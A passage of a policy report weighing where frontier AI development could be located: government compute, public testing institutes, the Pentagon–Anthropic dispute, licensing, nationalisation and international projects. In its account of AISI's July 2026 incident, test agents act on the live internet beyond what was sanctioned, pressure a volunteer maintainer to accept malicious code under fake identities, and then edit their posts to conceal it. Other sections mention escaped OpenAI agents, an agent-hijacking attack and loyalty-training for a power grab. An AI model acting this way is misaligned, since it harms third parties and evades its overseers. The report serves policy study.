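El Capitan could therefore train a model that was at the frontier in 2025, but the Energy Department built it to simulate nuclear weapons and would have to suspend that work during the training. A lab also runs many experiments before the final training run, and the labs have bought far more chips since 2025.

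The Top500 ranking of supercomputers makes the government look closer to the frontier than it is. In November 2026, El Capitan ranked second and Lux 14th. But the ranking is based on a test of the high-precision arithmetic that physicists need, and AI labs rarely submit their clusters for ranking.

The gap could narrow. In October 2025 the department announced a plan with Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle for Solstice, a machine with 100,000 chips. Oak Ridge expects delivery of another large machine, Discovery, in 2028. Governments can buy computers, but even these plans rely on the companies that supply the labs.

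### Budgets

About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and companies have promised $2.5 billion in computing time, model access and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its share sale, about sixteen times what the agencies committed. Darío Gil, the mission's director, told FedScoop that a lack of money was limiting the mission's impact.

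The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in the 2027 financial year. Both chambers rejected the request, and a Senate draft would allow at most about $468 million for Genesis work. In late November the department was still spending at the previous year's level, under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December. A lab can lease computers years ahead, which would be much harder for an agency that doesn't know its budget for next month.

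The Genesis Mission isn't trying to train a rival to Claude or GPT, so comparing it with the companies that make them is partly unfair. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes the aim as building a scientific platform. The work on Lux includes designing fusion power plants and forecasting river flows. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the department awarded $159 million to the mission's second-phase projects and $96 million to early-career researchers. These are sensible sums for scientific research. They show that the government has not tried to train a frontier model, rather than that it tried and failed. Congress could vote far more money if it decided that a national project was urgent.

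### Whether governments could hire the staff

Funding for computers would not necessarily attract people who know how to use them. The main US federal pay scale stops at a little under $200,000 a year, while the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. The contractors that run the Energy Department's laboratories can pay more than the federal scale allows, but they can't offer shares in a company whose value may double in a year.

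Lockwood, in *A critique of the call for public AI*, considers recruitment the biggest obstacle to expanding public AI. He has worked on government supercomputers and in the AI industry, and he thinks advocates underestimate how hard it is to keep experts whom both sectors want. He argues that experts will keep leaving government until it offers not only higher pay but also a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best people. Training newcomers won't solve the problem either, because they can leave once they learn what companies will pay them.

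In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal argue that the government should build and run its own AI alongside the private labs. They say decades of contracting out have left agencies paying high fees for uneven work, and cite the failed launch of the federal health insurance website. They think a "more affordable mission-driven staff" could build systems for public purposes and help the government better judge what companies try to sell it. Lockwood replies that affordable leading AI experts don't exist, and that the Energy Department has advanced science for decades through partnerships with companies, without making its own chips or running everything itself.

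Lockwood is more convincing than Sitaraman and Pascal about training a frontier model, because a project would need hundreds of experts who could earn several times as much elsewhere, but they are more convincing about judging other people's models. The Navy's reactor headquarters judges private shipyards' work without building ships itself. An agency that checks AI models can likewise be much smaller than a lab. Some researchers will accept lower pay to work at such an agency, and Britain has already hired some of them.

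### Public testers

Britain founded its AI Security Institute (AISI), originally called the AI Safety Institute, in 2023. It tests leading models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and tries to defeat their safeguards. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. Its early recruits included Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

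The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It runs similar tests on a much smaller budget. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2026.

Both institutes have found faults that labs then fixed. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that misled the model could take control of that computer and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI reported that the attack worked about half the time and that the company fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic has credited the two institutes with finding a general way past its safeguards, which led it to redesign part of them.

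These accounts come from the labs, which benefit from seeming cooperative, but the findings were specific, and the labs had missed them. The findings suggest that a public body can do expert work on frontier models even if it couldn't build one.

The institutes have more expertise than power. President Trump's 2026 order lets labs give the US government access to a model before release. The Cairo Review describes this as a voluntary 30-day process that protects the labs' secrets. A lab that expects an embarrassing result can decline to take part, although some executives reportedly now believe the government expects early access regardless of the order's terms. An institute that finds something alarming still has to persuade the lab or another part of the government to act.

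### AISI's own accident

In July 2026 AISI had the same kind of accident as the labs whose models it was testing. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 test runs in which agents from seven models had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions in one of its 35 runs, and the five remaining models took none in 44 runs.

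In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project and used several fake identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. An agent also left accounts and instructions on the developer site GitHub, which later agents found and used. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admitted that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

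AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It had no system for watching the agents during the test. In some runs it had set the task up wrongly, so the agent believed it could not succeed within the rules. OpenAI's agents had faced impossible tasks before they attacked Hugging Face. But AISI's agents sometimes misbehaved even when the task was possible, so the faulty instructions are only part of the explanation.

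AISI wrote that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". OpenAI had told the public about a very similar accident, the attack on Hugging Face, by 21 July, at least four days before the misbehaviour in AISI's tests began on 25 July. AISI still let agents onto the open internet without watching them.

AISI reacted much faster than OpenAI once it noticed the problem. On the morning of 28 July, its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI published its account a week later, on 4 August, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*. It had already informed GitHub and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind. It also planned an outside review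 by METR, though the two had not yet agreed on its scope.

The institute had less to lose from candour than a company about to sell shares, but it did publish its own mistakes as well as the models', in more detail than Anthropic, Google or Meta gave about comparable incidents. Its claim that it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour is too generous to itself, because it exposed a volunteer programmer to the behaviour when it should have tested the models on a simulated network.

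### Keeping models from thieves

Sitaraman and Pascal claim that the government is "generally quite good" at protecting state secrets and dangerous materials such as nuclear weapons, cyber weapons and disease samples. They also expect a classified facility to contain a dangerous model better than a corporate office would. Governments can vet staff, prosecute leakers and keep computers off the internet. Their intelligence agencies know how foreign spies work.

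Two US intelligence agencies have failed to keep their cyber weapons secure. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency. The next year, North Korean hackers used one of the tools in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted hospitals across England. Also in 2016, a CIA programmer copied a large part of the agency's hacking tools, and WikiLeaks published details of them in 2017. An internal CIA review concluded that the agency had put building the weapons ahead of protecting its own systems. Staff had shared administrators' passwords, and the agency might never have known of the theft if WikiLeaks had not published the details.

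US federal agencies have had other large security failures. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a vast number of classified documents from the National Security Agency. In 2015, the government's personnel office disclosed that hackers, whom American officials linked to China, had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people. In 2020, investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had got into at least nine federal agencies through SolarWinds, whose software was widely used.

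Nobody is known to have stolen a complete American nuclear warhead, so governments may be better at guarding heavy objects than files. Because model weights are files, the closest precedents are the thefts at the CIA and the National Security Agency. In both cases, the thief took material that anyone could copy and reuse.

This list is also a biased sample, since secrets that stay safe don't make the news. The labs have had thefts too, although they have had fewer secrets to protect and have protected them for less time. A secure government site would probably be safer than today's labs against outside hackers, mainly because it could stay offline. A private lab could isolate a model too, but it would have to stop selling access to it. It is much less clear that a government site would be safer against insiders.

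Governments can also impose their standards on a company without taking it over. The Defense Department gave Anthropic clearance for top-secret work after vetting it for 18 months. The clearance covered Anthropic's classified work and doesn't prove that its commercial models were equally safe, but inspectors who can vet one part of a lab could also vet the rest.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

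Governments already buy frontier AI and use it extensively. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how the relationship collapsed.

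In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that the law did not yet adequately address the surveillance AI made possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control. It offered to help the department move to another supplier.

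On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to accept the department's terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or infiltrate military systems. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

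More than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum dated after two of the three measures. It relied mainly on the claim that Anthropic had secret access to Claude after delivery, a claim the government later dropped.

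The government's better argument was that a private company shouldn't decide how an elected government fights. It also told the courts that the restrictions could leave commanders unsure what Claude would do and might disable systems during an operation, according to *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (Newsmax, 2026), a Reuters report. The government said it was acting because the company had refused contract terms, not because of the company's opinions.

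Two courts have since reached different results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and had denied it a fair process. MeriTalk reported that she permanently blocked the designation but left the department free to choose another supplier lawfully. Hegseth had also designated the company under a second law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that order by two votes to one. The majority said the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

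The majority did not dispute Lin's conclusions, because the two cases involved different laws. But its reasoning would allow the department to treat a safety restriction as a security risk even if the company had good motives for it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has, since 2018, reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

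This dispute is the best evidence so far of what an American government might do with control over a lab. The government used its power as a customer to press for fewer limits on a model, then punished the developer for refusing. Only one department under one administration did this, and another government might impose stricter limits than the labs do. But a public project has to be safe under whichever government comes next.

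Because Anthropic was a separate company, it could refuse, publish its reasons and sue. If the state had owned it, the president could have dismissed the official who refused, and the public might never have heard of the disagreement. But private ownership gave only limited protection. Hegseth told Anthropic that his department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, so one lab's refusal may change who supplies the model but not how the military uses it.

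### Ordering a stop

In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly it can take an AI model off the market. Anthropic received the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and was disabling both models that night. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

It was much less clear that the government had a good reason. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger. Officials had described a possible way around Fable's safeguards, but only verbally. Anthropic reviewed what it believed was the evidence and found that the model had identified a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. This is Anthropic's account, and officials may have had classified information they could not share.

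Before the launch, the government helped test Fable's safeguards, and the testers together spent thousands of hours on the work. If those tests had missed something serious, the government needed a way to weigh the new evidence against the old. Amazon's cloud business reportedly raised the alarm, and the Cairo Review concludes that cloud companies, labs, intelligence agencies and the White House improvised the decision between them. An improvised process may work inconsistently, stopping harmless models as well as dangerous ones, and labs will learn more about whom to lobby than about what to fix.

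### What governments could build, and how soon

Governments are currently best at testing frontier AI. AISI became a capable tester within about three years, despite July's accident, and the United States could expand CAISI in about the same time if Congress funded it. Governments are also competent buyers of AI, and they can already inspect a company's security. Inspecting all of a lab's work would require new authority and many more inspectors.

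The US government has some power to stop a model but no fair procedure for using it. Congress could write one in a single session. Finding staff who can judge the evidence within days would take longer, and the testing institutes are the obvious place to train them.

Governments are furthest from being able to train a frontier model from scratch. The US government could have enough computers by about 2028 if current plans hold, but it would still lack a team that had done the work before, and the labs would have more advanced models by then. For at least several years, a government that wanted its own frontier model would need the people who now work at the labs.

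## Where frontier AI development could be located

Moving frontier AI to a different institution could change who owns it, who runs it or who checks it. Most proposals change only one or two of these, and nearly all would place development in one of five locations.

| Location | Owner | Operator | Overseer | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private labs under their own promises | Shareholders | The lab | The lab's board, and any outsiders it admits | Responsible Care |
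| Private labs under licence | Shareholders | The lab | A public agency that can inspect the lab and stop it | Commercial nuclear power |
| Labs under state contracts and orders | Shareholders, perhaps including the state | The lab, within limits that officials set | The departments that buy from it and give it orders | Arms manufacturers |
| One national project | The state | A public agency or a contractor | Another part of the same government | The Manhattan Project |
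| An international project | Several governments, perhaps with private investors | A contractor | A board of member governments | Intelsat, a consortium that ran communications satellites |

### Private labs, with or without a licence

In September 2026, Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's technology chief, opposed both state ownership of AI labs and new safety rules, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes in AI firms*. He preferred to enforce existing laws when a product causes harm, and suggested that companies could pause some work voluntarily.

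Michael said he didn't know what kind of regulation would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. Going by OpenAI's own account, the attack would probably not have happened if the law had made OpenAI watch its test agents as closely as its customers' agents, and keep a test closed after agents had seized an internal service. Enforcing the law after an attack also does little good if the damage is more than a lab can pay for.

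The main evidence for leaving the labs alone is that they already have the staff and computers, and that some held back valuable work in 2026. But those labs decided for themselves how much to hold back, and earlier voluntary programmes achieved little without outside inspectors and a serious penalty.

Licensing would give an overseer power over a lab without changing who owns or runs it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how this could grow out of existing rules. A lab would start by telling the government about any very large training run it planned. Later it would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually it might need approval before starting, as companies do before launching a rocket. Inspectors would audit large data centres for undeclared training, and regulators could refuse to authorise a release. Only labs that complied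 could buy large numbers of advanced chips, a rule that a government could enforce more easily than most because very few companies make those chips.

Anthropic wants the government to have legal power to block the deployment of dangerous models, with fines that are based on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with each violation. The plan would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research, according to Quartz (2026).

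A regulator with power only over public releases could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test. Belfield's version is better on this point because it also covers training.

Congress has been considering weaker measures. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a 269-page draft that would require developers to publish a safety framework and undergo a form of outside audit, and would bar them from punishing whistleblowers. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that states could no longer legislate on how companies build their systems. Such a law could leave labs with less oversight than they have now unless it also gave the federal government the power to stop a lab. Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported in September that only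 one safety bill, from two Republican senators and a Democrat, seemed to have a chance of passing before 2027.

The evidence for licensing comes from industries where a regulator could halt operations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed Peach Bottom and kept the Millstone reactors out of service, and airlines compete fiercely under common safety rules yet rarely crash. The evidence against it comes from cases where regulators knew too little, as the FAA did with Boeing, or were too close to the industry, as in Japan.

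An AI regulator could also lose its independence quickly. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reports that after the president ordered a voluntary review of new models, officials told the government's own testing centre to stop its similar work while they carried out the order. A licensing agency would need a statute and a budget that officials couldn't suspend.

A licence based on computing power might not remain effective either. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its framework that training a dangerous model may come to require fewer operations. If a small company could do it on ordinary rented computers, inspecting a few giant data centres would no longer protect the public. Belfield admits that his proposals depend on frontier training staying large, expensive and visible.

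### Control through contracts, orders and shares

A state can direct a lab without owning it. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) argues that nationalisation usually begins with subsidies, purchases, export controls and small shareholdings, and that by this definition it has already begun. State control could grow without anyone planning it if officials took one more power after each scare, such as vetting a lab's staff, choosing its customers or directing its computers. Eventually the state would make the lab's decisions while its owners kept the profits.

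Contracts have given the US government little leverage so far. Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* recounts that the Defense Department awarded four labs contracts worth up to $200 million each in 2025. Anthropic raised about 400 times the maximum value of one contract in its share sale. Government orders are much more powerful, since a single letter took two of Anthropic's models off the market within hours.

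The best arguments for control by order are this speed and the fact that experienced staff stay where they are. But the Defense Department used its position to demand fewer limits on Claude and then punished Anthropic for refusing. A department that wants a product has the same conflict of interest that the Atomic Energy Commission had over plutonium.

Several politicians and executives want the state to own shares as well. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take 50% of the largest AI companies, and President Trump called the idea of public stakes "very interesting", according to Dolan's *Automatic for the people?*. Sam Altman was suggesting a 5% government stake in each leading company, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026). These plans are mainly about sharing profits. A 5% stake wouldn't let the state decide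 how a lab trains its models, although a 50% stake might.

Owning shares in AI companies could make the government a worse regulator. Michael Bloomberg argued that it would turn Washington from a regulator into an investor seeking profit, according to *Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump’s AI ownership plan would make ‘George Orwell blush’* (2026). If the government owned 5% of a company worth $2 trillion, and an order to stop a training run cut the share price by a fifth, the government would lose $20 billion. With a 50% stake, it would lose $200 billion. Kalash would put the shares in a separate fund with limited voting rights and keep its managers away from regulators. That would help, but the president and Congress would still know how much money the government would lose from a stop order.

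### One national project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Altman has voiced some sympathy for the idea. The government could run such a project itself or, as at Los Alamos, own the facilities and have a contractor operate them. Only the second looks possible within a few years, because the government has no team that has trained a frontier model.

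Spencer Ackerman makes the most radical case for taking over the labs in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026). He argues that their leaders are untrustworthy, that outsiders can't tell whether the labs are building an extinction machine or committing fraud, and that the public must prevail on what he calls a question of sovereignty. He would pay the owners nothing, and he proposes using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct companies' production for national defence.

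His complaint about secrecy is largely right. The public knew almost nothing about what OpenAI's agents were doing until Hugging Face and other outsiders noticed. But an inspector with a legal right of entry would also solve that problem, and a secret national project might make it worse.

Confiscation would face serious legal obstacles. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not given him the power. Belfield notes that the Defense Production Act mainly makes companies fill government orders first. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) thinks a literal reading of the act might allow the president to take control of so much computing power that nobody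 else could train a frontier model, but she says this is contested.

Buying the labs at market price would cost the government trillions of dollars. Anthropic alone sought a valuation of nearly $2 trillion, about 400 times what federal agencies have committed to the Genesis Mission. Much of that value might disappear as staff left, so the government could end up with a weaker lab than the one it paid for.

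Ackerman's plan also has a political problem, because whichever government was in power would control the labs once the state seized them. Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes nationalisation in every form, including profit-sharing partnerships. He describes markets as a process of discovery, in which companies learn what works by trying different things. If the government owned part of the industry, he argues, officials would choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He would deal with the dangers through broad taxes and general regulations.

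Thierer is probably right that a national project would innovate less. This matters most to people who want AI to advance quickly, while someone who thinks AI is moving too fast for safety work to keep up could count slower progress as a benefit. His argument is also much stronger against state ownership than against licensing, because several licensed labs could keep trying different approaches.

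The record of the Navy's reactors is the best evidence for a national AI project. The main evidence against one is the record of NASA, the weapons plants and the government biology laboratories, together with the finding that governments are reluctant to punish other public bodies. A national project could adopt the Navy's methods, but AI is a less stable technology than naval reactors.

### An international project

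Belfield ranks a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies above both a private project and a national one. The partners would share the cost of a very large computing centre and train frontier models there.

| What a project should be | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
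| Unlikely to provoke a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

He expects an allied project to be peaceful partly because the United States would find it hard to persuade its allies and several companies to join a surprise attack in secret, which gives rivals less to fear. The allies could also contribute equipment that the United States needs, since Taiwan makes the most advanced chips and the Netherlands makes the machines used to produce them.

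These ranks are Belfield's judgement and don't come from accident records. They also treat all private labs alike, although a licensed lab might do much better than an unlicensed one on security and safety. The allied project's last place for feasibility deserves more weight than one row in seven, because the project has to be built before it can protect anyone.

Belfield's closest model is the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States ran with allies whose level of access depended on how much they paid. He admits the programme became notorious for delays and excessive costs. He also expects that the US government would make most decisions and merely consult its partners, whose main protection would be the right to leave.

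Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, sets out a more detailed plan, modelled on Intelsat, in *An international project to develop AGI*. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and ban other AI training runs above a certain size unless the project approved them. Half of the computers would be in the United States.

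America would hold 52% of the shares and votes, so it could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. America and the other founders would together hold 67%, just enough to pass a major decision even if every non-founding member objected. Members other than America could therefore block an American decision to release a model, but they couldn't block its decisions on day-to-day management, where NASA and OpenAI made many of their mistakes.

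For stronger protection, the plan would also give all the founding governments access to switches that disable the computers, and each would hold part of the encrypted model weights. The author concedes that the United States might reject the switches, and is now less sure that an international project is desirable, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might solve the problem of controlling AI.

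There is little direct evidence on how an AI project owned jointly by governments would perform. Intelsat shows that governments can own a technical system together, but its satellites were far less dangerous than frontier AI and less useful as weapons. Meanwhile, an article in Lawfare describes a growing number of state-backed AI initiatives that put national interests ahead of cooperation, including support for "national champion" labs.

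### The argument for a single project

People who want one public project, national or international, usually rely on four premises:

1. The labs are racing one another.
2. Racing makes them less safe.
3. A single project would not race.
4. The state would run it competently.

Anthropic and OpenAI both cited rivals when they loosened their safety rules, which is good evidence that the labs are racing. The pauses of 2026 show that the race has some limits, but the labs kept the pauses short.

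Racing can damage safety, as when Boeing hurried to match Airbus. But Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson point out in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that competition can also improve safety. Rivals examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to make safer products if customers can tell the difference. Altman's pledge to match Anthropic on outside evaluators is an example, although OpenAI kept it only in part.

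The historical cases suggest that racing is most dangerous when failures are hard to see or slow to appear, and that a regulator can reduce the danger by imposing the same rules on everyone. They also show that removing competition isn't enough to prevent accidents. The CDC had no competitor in its anthrax research, but its laboratories still sent out live bacteria by mistake.

The claim that a single project would not race is the least convincing of the four. Even without a Western competitor, such a project would still be competing with China. The argument is supposed to justify a new Manhattan Project, but the commission that called for one wanted it to be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

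Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger could make the race with China either more or less intense. Combining all Western computing power might lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time to pause when the systems became dangerous. But China might merge its own projects, try harder to steal American models or blockade Taiwan. Bureaucracy could also slow the American project, and if leaders had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to explain a pause.

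The first Manhattan Project supports their doubts. The United States started it because it feared a German bomb. In late 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that Germany had given up its attempt, and he left Los Alamos. Almost all of his colleagues stayed, and the work continued after Germany surrendered. A project can keep its pace after the reason for hurrying is gone, because its managers want to finish it and governments find new uses for the result.

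Whether the state would run an AI project competently depends on the project's design. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the state should create one, but she proposes seven safety features in case it does. Several address failures described earlier in this report.

| Proposed feature | How it would work | A failure it might have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| A protected way to dissent | Someone represents an anonymous objector until the dispute is settled | *Challenger*, where engineers had to prove that launching was unsafe |
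| Pause rules | Both technical staff and leaders can order an emergency stop | OpenAI's decision in June 2026 to let its test continue |
| A board with binding power | Experts must approve each new model and each extension of its permissions | *Columbia*, where managers judged both schedule and safety |
| Separate risk monitors | A team that doesn't manage the risks estimates them at each checkpoint | The weapons plants' judgement of their own safety |

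Her proposal also includes a division to watch foreign projects, work on verifying international agreements, and limits on using AI to speed up AI research. She also wants an urgent channel for bad news, modelled on an American intelligence system from 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour. A comparable channel might have alerted OpenAI's leaders to the agents' message board sooner.

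These are sensible proposals, and a licensed private lab could adopt most of them. The binding board is the hardest to guarantee. Hastings-Woodhouse would have Congress give the board legal authority, but in 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of several supposedly independent boards while those members challenged their dismissals in court. If the president can replace a safety board's members, the board is a weak check on a project the president wants.

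### How safe a single project would have to be

A single project could be safer overall than several labs even if it were more dangerous than any one of them. Suppose, using invented figures, that five labs each have a 2% chance of a severe accident in any year. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. A single project would be safer by this measure only if its own yearly chance of an accident was below 9.6%, which is nearly five times the chance at each lab.

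If all the labs would fail from the same cause, such as a hidden flaw in a shared training method, either every lab has an accident or none does. The chance of at least one accident is then only 2%, so the single project would have to be as safe as an individual lab. If half of each lab's risk came from a shared cause and half from its own mistakes, the threshold would be about 5.9% (1 − 0.99⁶).

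The relevant threshold depends on the kind of accident. If a single accident would be an irreversible catastrophe, we should care about the chance of at least one. Shared causes of failure lower that chance for separate labs, which makes a merger much less attractive. If the accidents are like oil spills, the damage adds up, so we should care about the expected number. Five labs with a 2% annual risk each would have 0.1 accidents a year on average, whether or not they fail together. A single project would then be better at any annual risk below 10%, provided that its accidents were no larger than theirs.

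The calculation also assumes that a merger would reduce the amount of dangerous work. A project that took over five labs' computers and ran as many agents as the labs had combined might have five times as many chances to fail as one lab. In that case, merging would reduce the risk only if the project also did less dangerous work or did it more carefully.

Disruption during the transfer could cancel the benefit for years. Suppose a settled project would have a 6% yearly risk of an accident, well below the labs' 9.6%, but confusion, departures and hurried security changes raised it to 12% for the first two years. Its cumulative risk would stay higher than the labs' for almost three and a half years. If the most dangerous models arrive within that time, the merger would have made things worse.

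The risk of theft is harder to quantify. A single project would give thieves fewer security systems to attack, and it could get the government's best protection. But Hadshar and Davidson expect more serious attacks because it would hold the most valuable secrets in the world. They think a merger would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill and the strongest motive. Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed secrets from the original Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union despite its wartime security.

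The sum also leaves out racing and the abuse of power. If a settled project had a 6% yearly risk of an accident instead of 9.6%, its advantage would be 3.6 percentage points. An added 4% yearly chance that someone would use the project to seize power would outweigh that, even if a seizure were no worse than an accident.

### Concentrated power

This danger is the main reason Hadshar and Davidson tentatively oppose a single Western project. A merger would remove the rival labs, whose staff have the skill and the motive to expose misconduct. It would reduce access to advanced AI, because a monopoly has less reason to sell its best systems cheaply or at all. It would also tie the project closely to the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power.

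If a single project developed frontier AI, then in the worst case a small group could use it to take permanent control. The group's members might secretly train the AI to be loyal to them, and few outsiders would know enough to discover this. Officials could write rules against it, but Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the rules. Competing labs check one another for commercial reasons, even if a government would prefer that they didn't.

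They hold this view with little confidence. They say they could be wrong if only a single project could be made secure, if regulation could not control racing between Western labs, or if someone designed a central project that reliably shared its technology and resisted a coup. Their judgement also depends on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from AI escaping human control is below 10%. Someone who thinks the danger is much greater would be more willing to accept concentrated power in exchange for a slower race.

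Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives the main argument on the other side. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the first project to build AGI could become so much stronger than everyone else that it was effectively a world government. The note argues that this possibility makes a public project run by several democracies more attractive. Company boards were never meant to exercise political power, and a chief executive could deceive or ignore them. In a project shared by several democracies, if one government became authoritarian, the others could resist it. The note doesn't claim that such a project would be best overall.

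The two positions depend on how far one lab could get ahead of the others. If the labs stay within a few months of each other, as Amodei says the American ones usually are, keeping them separate preserves a check on each. If one lab could get far ahead within weeks, competition would no longer protect anyone, and who controlled that lab would matter a great deal.

*AGI and World Government* observes that a company's own government could watch it and take it over by force, which is a check on even a runaway private lab. No other body inside the country is strong enough to do that to the government's own project, so only other countries could check it. This is an argument for making a public project multilateral, or for keeping the labs private under strong government oversight.

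A regulator could also limit the leading lab's advantage without merging labs. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It could also be required to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power. This would keep its rivals close, but it would also create more copies that could be stolen.

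### Splitting the functions

Some proposals would centralise only the most dangerous work. Hadshar and Davidson suggest one version in which a single project would do only pretraining and safety testing. It would have to share near-frontier models with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell the results. One closely watched body would then hold the most capable models, but since it would sell no products, it would not lose customers by waiting.

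Belfield compares a central AI project to a uranium enrichment plant. The plant enriches uranium to a low level and ships it to power stations, while inspectors check that nobody diverts it to make weapons. Similarly, a central project could send trained models to licensed companies, and inspectors could watch for copying and for extra training that added dangerous abilities.

The comparison shows the plan's appeal but also a weakness. Low-enriched uranium needs much more processing before it can go into a bomb, and a power station uses it up, whereas a thief could run a stolen model immediately and copy it without limit. The central project could avoid this problem by keeping the weights and letting companies use the models remotely, though Belfield notes that running the models in several places would be faster and more efficient.

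The line between training and products may also be hard to draw. Labs now teach their models a great deal through reinforcement learning after pretraining, and OpenAI found one of its escaped agents during a training run. If companies could do this later training themselves, they could add dangerous abilities outside the monitored site. But if the central project did all the training, the companies would be little more than resellers, and the project would be almost as powerful as a complete monopoly.

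A less drastic split, which Hadshar and Davidson also mention, would leave training with several labs and give a central body the power to approve any model significantly more capable than existing ones. This is very close to licensing. It would slow the race without giving one organisation control of every model, and a country could introduce it without moving staff or computers. However, there would still be several sites to guard.

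### What should change a reader's mind

The labs are mostly still working under their own promises. These findings would be reasons to move them.

| Finding | Move |
|---|---|
| A lab gives up its place at the frontier to keep a promise, and outsiders can confirm it | Stay with promises for longer |
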